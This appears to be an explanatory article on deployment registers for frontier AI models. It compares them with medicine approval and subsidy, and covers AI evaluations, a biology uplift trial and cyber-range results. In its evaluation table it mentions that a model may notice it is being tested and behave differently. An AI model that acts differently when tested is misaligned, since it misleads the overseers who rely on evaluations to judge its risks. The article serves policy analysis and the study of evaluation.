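# Approval and deployment registers for frontier AI models

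## What a register of deployable AI models is

A deployment register is an official list that a state uses to decide, or only to record, which artificial intelligence models companies may offer to the public. States have long kept comparable lists of medicines, pesticides and nuclear material. Registers for AI are new and their designs differ a good deal, but in all of them a developer wants to release a finished model and the state must decide who outside the company, if anyone, may use it and on what terms.

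A developer can release a model by selling access through a website or a programming interface, by admitting only customers it has vetted, or by publishing the model for anyone to download. A company that sells access can quickly withdraw it, but neither the company nor the state can recall downloaded copies.

### Models and the evidence about them

A frontier model is a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) at or near the highest capability available at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, uses much the same definition. Because the highest available capability keeps rising, regulators have looked for something they can measure, and most have settled on the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

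A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and a system card is the document in which a developer reports its evaluations and describes its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in it. In a safety case, the developer also argues from the evidence that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting, which gives an official a claim to accept or reject rather than just results to interpret. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries, where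 engineers keep the safety case up to date from the start of development until they decommission the system.

### Four kinds of list, and the reverse arrangement

The quickest way to tell registers apart is to see what happens to an unlisted model. A "positive list" here means a register that a model must be on before a company may deploy it or public money may be used to pay for it.

| Arrangement | Position of a model that is not on the list | What the authority judges |
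|---|---|---|
| Notification register | If the model met the criteria, its developer has broken a reporting duty | Whether the filing is complete and honest |
| List that triggers extra duties | The developer may deploy it under the ordinary rules | Whether the model is risky enough to need more |
| Positive list for deployment | Nobody may offer it to the public | Whether the model is safe enough to admit |
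| Positive list for public payment | Companies may sell it, but the state does not pay for it | Whether the benefit justifies the price |
| Everything allowed until blocked | Developers may deploy it | Whether there are grounds to stop it |

A developer benefits from getting onto a positive list and from staying off a list that triggers duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the developer of such a model has more obligations than its competitors. The keeper of a duty-triggering list therefore has to look for models that belong on it, while the keeper of a positive list can wait for developers to apply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes compute thresholds and companies' own safety frameworks for prescribing what developers must do as capability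 rises while hardly addressing who downstream may obtain that capability.

A positive list of models cleared for deployment rests on what lawyers call approval regulation. The applicant carries the burden of proof and cannot market the product until the authority approves it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes approval regulation as licensing and certification that legally clear a product for development, production and marketing, and takes the American regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power as its templates. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI.

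When products are allowed until an authority blocks them, the burden falls on the authority, which usually acts after the public has begun using the product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 because it found that collecting and processing personal data for training had broken EU privacy law. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures.

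A register that only requires notification can grow into one that requires approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes such a path for training runs, which come before deployment. Companies would begin by notifying the government of a planned frontier run. As risks rose, regulators could require a risk assessment before the run, perhaps a safety case like those for nuclear plants, and eventually prior approval. Much of the dispute over modest registers is about what they might become, so an assessment of a notification register should consider this possibility.

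### What an entry covers

An authority has to decide what it is listing. Sun and colleagues reviewed definitions in the academic literature and in more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that most of them did not clearly distinguish an AI model from an AI system. They propose that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, and that a system consists of one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. A model includes any adapters (small sets of extra weights that a developer trains to adjust a finished model) but not the system prompt (standing instructions that a company gives the model before each conversation). Filters that screen questions and answers are hard to classify, because some are simple rules and others are themselves trained.

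Whether a register lists a model's weights or a product built on them matters because the same weights can be released with different safeguards. Anthropic's two September products, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is on general sale, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. An official who lists the weights admits a model with that capability to the register, whereas listing Fable 5.1 admits the same weights behind a set of filters, and that decision depends mainly on the quality of the filters.

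Even a register entry for a single product may involve more than one model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the June predecessor, Fable 5, handed certain risky requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so its customers were sometimes talking to a different model. Test evidence also has to match the entry. Anthropic runs some evaluations on the Mythos configuration to find out what the underlying model can do, and others on Fable to see what the public will encounter. A regulator would want both sets, because the results without safeguards show the risk if the safeguards fail.

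A further difficulty is that models change over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against basing regulation on "the model" at all. He writes that developers already update weights almost weekly, that some of these updates resemble bug fixes, and that researchers are working on models that would keep learning while in use. He also observes that several thresholds predate "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run, and so failed to cover systems plainly at the frontier. Ball would instead regulate the company and everything it develops, including models it uses only internally.

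A developer entry goes out of date more slowly than a version entry. But a buyer can't learn from it whether a particular product passed any evaluation, and a careful company can still release a dangerous model. A register of developers is therefore better suited to supervising how companies behave than to deciding which products to admit.

A register that lists services can miss problems in the underlying model. The Italian order applied to ChatGPT as a service, but the personal data at issue may already have affected the model's weights, and changing the service would not undo that. In other cases, the fault is in the service. In a Chinese case about the companion app AlienChat, the court held the app's developers, rather than the maker of the underlying model, responsible for obscene output because the developers' own additions had elicited it.

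For deployment decisions, the most useful entry probably combines a named version of the weights, the safeguards around it, and the class of customers who may use it, along with a rule on how large a change requires a new filing. Open-weight models are the exception because, as Ball notes, people who hold the weights can remove the safeguards, often with little computation. An authority that admits an open-weight model should therefore assume that it is admitting the model without safeguards.

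### The registry proposals of 2023 and 2024

The simplest published design is in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), a short commentary published that July, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. At the time, governments knew only what companies chose to disclose about large models. The commentary proposes that each country register generative models above a threshold of size and capability, set near or slightly above GPT-4. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would not hand over the weights or the data itself. Deploying an unregistered model would be unlawful. Using one would be too, so every business customer would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

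McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked the idea out in detail in September 2024, with Hadfield among the authors. A developer would register a model before giving the public access to it. The authors considered earlier registration and rejected it for the time being, since developers abandon many models along the way and cannot report capabilities they have not yet measured. A model would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

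- at least 10^26 floating-point operations in training;
- at least 10^14 tokens (fragments of text) of training data;
- at least 10^12 parameters active while it runs;
- at least 10^23 operations, if the training data came mainly from a high-risk field such as biological sequences, chemical weapons or cyberattack, or if tests showed that the model made such work easier.

Each filing would cover the company and its contact details, the model's size, architecture, training computation and data, the hardware, and the security around the weights. It would also state whether any part of the model is open, what the model is for, how the developer monitors it after release, and the results of any evaluations the developer had run. McKernon and colleagues rejected mandatory evaluations, mandatory standards and licensing because they judged the science too immature.

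To reduce paperwork, the proposal would let a developer group related models into a family and file in full only for the most capable members. A new version would need a complete filing if it exceeded the previous maximum by about 20 percent in size, computation, training data or a measured dangerous capability. A model released more than two years after the first registration would need a new family. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. Only approved officials would see the contents, though anyone could look up whether a given model was registered. Fines would be a share of annual turnover or a daily sum, but the ban on using unregistered models was expected to be the main means of enforcement.

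Both designs are notification registers, because the office has no grounds to refuse a developer who files honestly, though they resemble positive lists in that nobody may use a qualifying model that is missing from the register. The distinction is less clear in the 2023 version, where the penalties for deceptive or inadequate disclosure include de-registration. Since using an unlisted model is unlawful, the office can block a model by removing it from the register. McKernon and colleagues insist that their registry is no "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, yet they also list licensing, tiered access and mandatory third-party evaluation among the things it could later support. They also suggest a visible mark for registered products, described in one version as a "stamp of approval". Such a mark could easily mislead, because registration does not involve approval.

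Both are early proposals, and their numbers are out of date. The 2024 thresholds excluded every model released before January of that year and were meant to cover the generation then in development. McKernon and colleagues expected to revise them continually, whereas Ball objects that a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller firms as the technology spreads. The larger gap is that the main fields in the 2024 design do not include who may use which version, which is most of what an official would need to know about a pair like Fable and Mythos.

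### The two errors

An authority that keeps a list can err by admitting a harmful model or by keeping out a useful one. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* uses the statistical terms Type I and Type II errors, respectively, for these mistakes in product approval in general.

Wrong approvals are easier to notice than wrong refusals. *The Australian experiment*, an article on public reimbursement of surgical and diagnostic procedures between 1998 and 2004, explains that a wrongly approved procedure has identifiable victims and the error tends to correct itself, whereas nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited from a wrongly refused one, and the mistake persists. Officials who answer for visible victims therefore have a reason to refuse too much. *Drug Evaluations* argues that the US Food and Drug Administration does so, and that it largely ignores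 the harm of keeping out safe and effective drugs.

The comparison holds only partly for AI. A wrong admission can correct itself only if the product can be withdrawn, which is possible for a hosted service but practically impossible for published weights. The harm must also be traced to the model, and the victim of a fraud or a break-in may never learn which model the attacker used. Wrongly admitting some AI models is therefore a more lasting mistake than wrongly admitting a surgical procedure, and the case for caution is strongest when the weights will be public.

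A notification register doesn't involve refusals, but its threshold leads to similar mistakes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that this happens because most risks vary continuously, while a threshold is a sharp cutoff. A small model trained on biological data can fall below a limit designed for large general models, a gap the 10^23 condition is meant to close. A large but harmless model falls above the limit, so its developer pays for filings that don't make anyone safer.

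Who suffers from the errors depends partly on how testing works. In Carpenter and Ting's theoretical model, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does and can run public experiments before it applies for approval. When the experiments are short, the regulator is more likely to wrongly approve products from large firms, which can test cheaply, and its wrong refusals fall mainly on small firms. When the experiments are long, the pattern reverses. Nobody has shown which case frontier AI resembles, but in this model a regulator that sets the length of testing also influences which companies benefit from its mistakes.

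When a developer sells one model in two configurations, an authority does not have to approve or reject the model as a whole, but the product's filters can still block harmless requests or allow harmful ones. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's filters will continue to block some harmless requests because the company chose a wider safety margin for a model with stronger cyber abilities.

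## Medicines: approval, expert committees and price

In many countries a new medicine has to get onto two positive lists. A regulator decides whether a company may sell it, and another body decides whether public money will pay for it. The two can reach opposite conclusions about the same drug, as they did in Australia with donanemab. Eli Lilly sells this antibody as Kisunla for early Alzheimer's disease. It helps the immune system clear amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in July 2024, and Australia's regulator followed in May 2025. Two months later, the Australian government's advisory committee on medicine subsidies advised against subsidising it.

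### Permission to sell

A company usually tests a new drug in three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take it so that researchers can look for harm and find tolerable doses. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for early signs of benefit. Phase 3 trials are larger and supply most of the evidence for approval, so people in the industry call them pivotal. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), by two officials who then held senior posts at the FDA, puts the cost of a single pivotal study at $30 million to $150 million and the average time to market at more than seven years.

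American law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, meaning evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, explains that the aim is to separate the drug's effect from everything else that could make patients seem better. A disease may ease by itself, patients may respond simply to being treated, and hopeful doctors may see improvement that isn't there.

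Donanemab's main trial, which enrolled 1,736 people and lasted 76 weeks, combined the usual precautions. A control group received a placebo, so the researchers could see how far people would decline without the drug. The trial assigned people to the two groups at random (randomisation), so the groups had no systematic differences at the start. Neither the participants nor the staff who assessed them knew who was taking the drug (blinding). Eli Lilly chose the main outcome, or endpoint, before it saw any results. The endpoint was the change in a combined score for thinking and everyday functioning. A company that picks its endpoint afterwards can usually find some measure on which its drug looks good. On the combined score, people taking donanemab declined about 22 percent less than people taking the placebo.

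Poor execution can ruin a well-designed trial. The FDA gives the example of a trial in which many participants can tell from the drug's side effects which treatment they are on, and the endpoint depends partly on their effort. Trials of donanemab carry some of this risk because the drug can cause swelling and small bleeds in the brain that show up on scans.

The choice of endpoint often determines how long a trial takes. A clinical endpoint measures how patients feel or function, or how long they survive. A surrogate endpoint is a substitute that researchers can often measure sooner, such as a blood count or the amount of amyloid in the brain. The FDA can grant "accelerated approval" based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, this route has existed since 1992,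 and a confirmatory trial follows. Eli Lilly initially sought accelerated approval for donanemab, but the FDA declined in January 2023 because too few participants had taken the drug for a full year.

A very large trial can detect a difference too small to matter to patients, so the FDA also asks whether the effect is clinically meaningful. A company may instead try to show that its drug is no worse than an existing one, but the trial could give the same result if neither drug worked. The agency considers every relevant trial in a development programme. Otherwise, a company could run many trials and submit only the favourable ones. A well-run trial that finds no effect can cast doubt on several that found one, unless there is a convincing explanation for the difference.

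### One pivotal trial or two

For decades the FDA read the law as requiring two successful trials. In 1997 Congress changed the law to let the agency accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results from a related disease, similar drugs or laboratory work on how the drug acts. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary, who was then the FDA's commissioner, announced that one trial would become the default.

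The case for two trials is statistical. Under the usual test, a drug with no effect has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing one trial by luck, and about a 0.06 percent chance of passing two independent trials (0.025 × 0.025). Prasad and Makary accept this arithmetic but argue that it applies to companies that test inert substances, whereas modern developers usually know a good deal about a drug's mechanism before a pivotal trial begins. They add that a second trial helps little if both have a weak control group or a dubious endpoint. They would still ask for two trials when a drug's mechanism is vague or the outcome is short-term or unstable.

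The proportion of passing drugs that work therefore depends heavily on how promising the candidates are when they enter the trial. The invented figures below assume 1,000 candidate drugs, trials that detect 90 percent of the drugs that work, and a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug passes.

| Candidates that work | Trials required | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Share of passes that are mistakes |
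|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | One | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 of 1,000 | Two | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| 500 of 1,000 | One | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 500 of 1,000 | Two | 405 | 0.3 | Under 0.1% |

A second trial greatly reduces wrong approvals when most candidate drugs are useless, but helps much less when half of them work. In both cases, it also rejects a tenth of the good drugs that passed the first trial. The FDA similarly says in its draft that one trial at the usual level of significance may not be enough when there is little prior reason to expect a drug to work.

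It is doubtful that the default has formally changed. Both officials have since left the agency. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026), a legal commentary, notes that the June draft presents one trial plus confirmatory evidence as a routine path but does not explicitly endorse a single-trial default. It also reports a letter in which the acting commissioner said the agency lists its policies in its guidance database. Other lawyers see a larger shift. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) says that, under the draft, the FDA may have to justify demanding a second trial. The agency took comments until 22 September, and even a final version would not be binding.

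The practical difference may be small. Prasad and Makary say that most cancer drug approvals were already based on single trials, and a cancer drug developer told BioSpace that she had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s.

### Review, conditions and monitoring

FDA staff examine the company's data themselves. For most new drugs, they aim to decide within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six months if the drug gets priority. When a decision is difficult, the agency can consult an advisory committee of outside specialists, which discusses the evidence and votes in public. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. In June 2024, the committee on donanemab voted 11 to 0 that the drug was effective and 11 to 0 that its benefits outweighed its risks.

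The second vote matters because the FDA approves an effective drug only if it also finds that the benefits exceed the risks under the conditions of use on the label. It may demand a larger and more certain benefit from a more dangerous drug. An approval thus covers a particular use in particular patients, although American doctors may still prescribe the drug for other purposes. Donanemab's label has a prominent warning about brain swelling and bleeding, and includes instructions to scan patients before and during treatment. The FDA also restricts the supply of some hazardous drugs to certified doctors or pharmacies.

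Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect, so companies have to keep reporting suspected harms after approval. The FDA can then require further studies, change the label or withdraw the drug, but companies have less reason to cooperate once they no longer need permission. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, finds that both the FDA's ability to act and its record of acting successfully drop significantly once a product is on the market.

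The same study argues that approval both screened existing evidence and caused companies to produce new evidence. It draws on Amy Kapczynski, a member of the project's advisory council, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The incentive is clearly real, since companies would not spend $100 million on a trial without expecting something in return. It is harder to say how much of the improvement in evidence came from regulation, because laboratory science and statistics advanced over the same decades.

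The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach transfers best to particular AI applications, where a regulator can check safety and benefit for a known use, and poorly to general-purpose base models, whose possible harms may be impossible to list in advance. It does not treat the FDA as a template for AI, and it criticizes the use of industry fees to fund FDA reviews, because the agency must regularly submit its budgets to the companies it regulates. It also notes that doctors and insurers provide another check, because they can decline to recommend or pay for a drug that the FDA has approved.

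### Permission to be paid for

In Australia, a company generally cannot supply a medicine until it is on the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods, which the Therapeutic Goods Administration keeps. Donanemab entered the register on 21 May 2025. Australians could then buy it, but the Albany Advertiser put the private cost at $40,000 to $80,000 a year. The government pays most of the cost of a medicine only if it is also on the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme, the national list of subsidised medicines.

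A medicine reaches that list through the Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC), an independent body whose members the government appoints. It meets three times a year, usually in March, July and November. In June 2026 it had 19 members: eleven hospital specialists (four of them in cancer medicine), two general practitioners, a pharmacist, two health economists, two consumer members and one industry representative, who also sits on the boards of three biotechnology companies. Separate subcommittees help it assess the economics and estimate how many patients will use a drug.

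Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC) considers a medicine's effectiveness, safety and cost-effectiveness compared with other treatments. The government cannot list a new medicine unless the committee recommends it. This gives PBAC more power than an FDA advisory committee, whose votes the agency can ignore.

Australia lets companies apply to PBAC while the regulator is still assessing a drug, to save time, and Eli Lilly did this for donanemab. According to PBAC's *Public Summary Document* (2025), the company wanted a subsidy for patients with mild cognitive impairment due to Alzheimer's disease or with mild Alzheimer's dementia. Standard care for these patients is help to stay physically, mentally and socially active, and those with dementia may also take drugs that ease the symptoms. Doctors must confirm that a patient has amyloid in the brain and should test for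 a gene that raises the risk of side effects, so the company also needed the agreement of the Medical Services Advisory Committee, which advises on public funding for tests and procedures.

MSAC (2025) reports that PBAC did not support funding for donanemab because it considered the potential benefits too small and uncertain to justify the heavy burden of treatment on patients. MSAC did not support funding for the tests either.

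The refusal did not contradict the regulators' approval. A regulator can approve a drug with a modest benefit and leave patients and doctors to decide whether it is worth taking. A payer also has to consider whether the same money would do more good elsewhere.

### The cost-effectiveness ratio

The usual tool for that comparison is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio:

ICER = (cost of the new treatment − cost of the comparator) ÷ (health from the new treatment − health from the comparator)

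The comparator is what patients would otherwise receive. Economists usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of that. AI models have no comparable unit of benefit.

Suppose a new drug costs $30,000 more per patient than the current treatment and gives each patient an extra 0.5 healthy years (all figures in this example are invented). The extra cost is $30,000 ÷ 0.5 = $60,000 per healthy year gained. A payer with a limit of $50,000 per healthy year would pay at most $50,000 × 0.5 = $25,000 extra per patient, so the extra cost would have to fall by $5,000.

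The company will probably have to absorb the whole reduction. If scans and infusions account for $8,000 of the extra $30,000, the drug accounts for the other $22,000, and its price has to fall to $17,000. A medicine that needs expensive tests is therefore worth less to its maker than an equally effective pill.

The ratio depends heavily on the estimated benefit. If the true gain is 0.1 healthy years rather than 0.5, the same $30,000 works out to $300,000 per healthy year rather than $60,000. Any single figure can therefore be unreliable when the benefit is as small and uncertain as donanemab's. If a drug is no better than its comparator, the ratio can't be calculated because the denominator is zero, and the payer has little reason to pay more than it already does.

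*Access unlocked*, a July 2026 report by Medicines Australia, the trade association of companies that develop new medicines, gives an example of that last case. In 2023, PBAC recommended mirikizumab, a drug for inflammatory bowel disease, on condition that it match the price of eight alternatives, some of which had already had compulsory price cuts. The manufacturer decided it could not sell at that price. The association also complains that the committee often gives too much weight to the cheapest comparator rather than to the treatment doctors would actually replace.

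Another dispute is over how much to discount future health benefits. PBAC uses a rate of 5 percent a year, and Medicines Australia wants 1.5 percent. A healthy year gained 20 years from now counts as about 0.38 of a year today at the current rate, and would count as about 0.74 at the proposed rate. A lower rate mainly favours preventive medicines and cures.

### Negotiation, rebates and shared risk

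A positive recommendation opens a negotiation between the company and the health department, which either side can end. In April 2026, Eli Lilly Australia (2026) announced that its diabetes drug Mounjaro would not join the subsidy scheme, although PBAC had finally recommended it. The company said it had tried four times to obtain a viable funding recommendation and that 11 countries already subsidised the drug for type 2 diabetes. A committee can therefore block a product from a payment list, but adding one also requires the seller's agreement.

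The published price of a listed medicine is often higher than what the government pays. The company returns part of the money as a rebate, usually under a confidential agreement. Other countries look at published prices when they bargain, so secrecy lets a manufacturer give one buyer a discount without revealing it to the others. However, it also means outsiders can't tell whether the government got a good deal. Medicines Australia reports that rebates from negotiated agreements came to 35 percent of spending on the scheme in 2024–25, up from 20 percent in 2017–18.

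Risk-sharing agreements deal with uncertainty about how many people will use a drug. The government and the company agree on an expected level of spending, and the company refunds some or all of any excess. If they expect $40 million a year and the government spends $50 million (invented figures again), a full refund costs the company $10 million. Medicines Australia says that companies have typically had to bear all of this risk, even though neither side controls how often doctors prescribe. It wants to limit the company's share to half, or $5 million here. The government has a clear interest in making the company bear the risk, because the company profits from every extra prescription and has a reason to underestimate demand.

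Bargaining over price continues after listing. Australian law requires price cuts 5, 10 and 15 years after a medicine is listed, and a cut to one drug can also lower the prices of others that the government treats as equivalent. In July 2026 the government was seeking a cut of about 40 percent on two multiple sclerosis drugs because a new competitor had arrived.

### England's new threshold

Australia has no official limit on the cost of a year of healthy life, but England has one and recently raised it. Until this year, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which appraises medicines for the National Health Service, used a standard range of £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that NICE would usually recommend a medicine below this range and did not consider one above it cost-effective.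 Within the range, the committee also weighed matters such as uncertainty and innovation.

Since April 2026, NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold range has been £25,000 to £35,000, an increase of 25 percent at the bottom and about 17 percent at the top. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025), NICE had not formally raised its thresholds since its creation in 1999. The new range applies to current and future appraisals, and NICE will not routinely reopen old refusals. Treatments for very rare diseases have a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000.

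Ministers made this decision, and NICE needed a formal direction from the health secretary before it could act. NICE argues that elected governments should set the level of spending in a tax-funded health service. Experts can estimate a medicine's cost per year of healthy life gained, but the limit on that cost is a political choice, and in this case it was also part of a trade agreement.

### Low prices and late launches

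The industry's main objection to price control is that companies will launch products late or not at all. Medicines Australia says that Australia has subsidised only about a quarter of the medicines launched worldwide over the past decade, against 46 percent in the UK and 88 percent in the United States. Only about half of submissions reach the subsidy list within 22 months of entering the Australian register. The association expects delays to worsen because the US government now compares American prices with those in other rich countries. A company that accepts a low price in Australia could lose revenue in the far larger American market, and may prefer not to sell to the Australian scheme.

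The association represents companies that would gain from higher prices, and it published these figures ahead of negotiations over the next national agreement on medicines. It wants an extra $47 billion in public spending over ten years. Its survey, in which 84 percent of members said Australia had become or would become a lower priority in their launch plans, is weak evidence because it relies on the stated plans of companies with an interest in the outcome. The percentages of subsidised medicines are more reliable, but they do not distinguish drugs that companies withheld over price from drugs that the committee rejected because, like donanemab, they seemed to offer too little benefit. Mounjaro and mirikizumab are better evidence because the committee recommended both and the companies refused the terms.

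NICE answers a similar complaint in England by saying that it recommends 91 percent of the treatments it evaluates, about 70 a year, and can approve very expensive ones if they work well, such as a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. England ranked sixth of 36 European countries for the availability of medicines in a 2024 survey by the European drug industry's own federation. NICE expects the higher threshold to add just three to five medicines a year, which suggests that the old limit kept out relatively few of the drugs that companies submitted. These figures do not count medicines that companies never submitted, so they do not show how many launches low prices prevent.

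Payers also point to opportunity cost. If a health service with a fixed budget pays more for one medicine, it has less to spend on nurses, operations and other drugs. Medicines Australia replies that refusing a medicine can move costs to hospitals and carers instead of saving money. That depends on the drug, and a full cost-effectiveness calculation should include any hospital costs the drug avoids.

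## What AI tests can show, compared with clinical trials

A drug company seeking approval or a subsidy submits mostly trial results, while the developer of a frontier model would submit mostly evaluations. Evaluations differ from trials in nearly every feature that lets a regulator trust a trial. A few of these differences favour AI testing, but most make it harder to use results to predict what will happen after release.

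| Feature | Drug trial | Evaluation of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed product | The company sells the same drug it tested | Developers change weights, filters and instructions, sometimes during testing |
| Defined use | A stated disease, dose and group of patients | Almost anything a user can ask |
| Sample | Patients who resemble those who will take the drug | Tasks that testers chose, often with few of the hardest kind |
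| Comparator | Placebo or existing treatment | Another model, an internet search, or nothing |
| Endpoint | Survival, symptoms or an accepted substitute | A task score that stands in for real harm or benefit |
| Effort to find the maximum effect | Early trials settle the dose, and later ones keep to it | Scores often rise with more computation, better tools and better prompts |
| Deliberate misuse | Rarely the main question | One of the main reasons to test |
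| Subject that may recognise the test | Blinding hides which treatment a patient gets | The model may notice the test and behave differently |
| How long a result stays relevant | Often decades | Often months |

A drug is tested on the kind of patients its label names, so the regulator knows roughly whom the results apply to. A general-purpose model has no such label, and because nobody can list everything its users will ask, testers can't draw a fair sample of requests. They write or collect tasks instead, so a score of 73 percent measures the model's performance only on those tasks.

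A trial also measures what happens on average when patients take a drug as directed. Much of the testing of frontier models concerns what a hostile person could do with one, and that person will search for the prompts and tools that work best. An official therefore needs an estimate near the maximum of what the model can do. Testers try to draw out that maximum, a process called elicitation, but they can never be certain that they have done enough.

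### A randomised trial with laboratory beginners

The nearest equivalent of a drug trial is an uplift trial, which compares people working with an AI model to people working without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

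The trial had most of the precautions of a good drug trial. Hong and colleagues registered the main endpoint before work began. Two couriers collected and shuffled the two groups' samples, so the assessors could not tell who had used AI. The participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected how hard they tried, though both groups reported similar effort and frustration.

The main endpoint was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with both a large hindrance and a large benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people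 finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability of some benefit. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A modest benefit is therefore the most plausible reading, though there may be no benefit.

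One secondary result shows why researchers need to fix the endpoint beforehand. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and that difference was significant. Researchers who were free to choose their main result afterwards could have reported that AI significantly improves beginners' laboratory work.

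A drug company needs to find an effect, so a small trial is a risk to it, whereas a developer that wants to show its model is safe needs to find no effect, and a small or very difficult trial usually produces that result. An authority should therefore not treat "no significant difference" as proof of safety. It could instead set the largest uplift it would tolerate and require the whole interval to fall below that limit, as in trials that aim to show a drug is no worse than an existing one. If the limit were a doubling of success on a typical task, these results would not meet it, because they are compatible with an uplift of up to 2.62 times.

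The study also did little, by design, to draw out what the models could do. Participants had four hours of general training in using AI. Two in five of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis, and some barely used the models. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that beginners would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. Skilled users, or beginners with better software around the model, might gain much more.

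The product being tested changed during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, the companies had released stronger models. The trial still gives regulators reason to be cautious about written tests, because frontier models were outscoring experts on biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) but helped beginners only modestly in a real laboratory. That gap may not be the same for the models of late 2026.

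### Ten attempts on a simulated network

Most evaluations involve no human participants. Testers give the model a task and see whether it succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

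AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which is a later saved version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this one succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The success rate appears to have doubled, but ten attempts give only a rough idea of the true rate. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

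where p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence.

| Checkpoint | Successes | Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 3 of 10 | (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384 | 11% to 60% |
| Later | 6 of 10 | (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384 | 31% to 83% |

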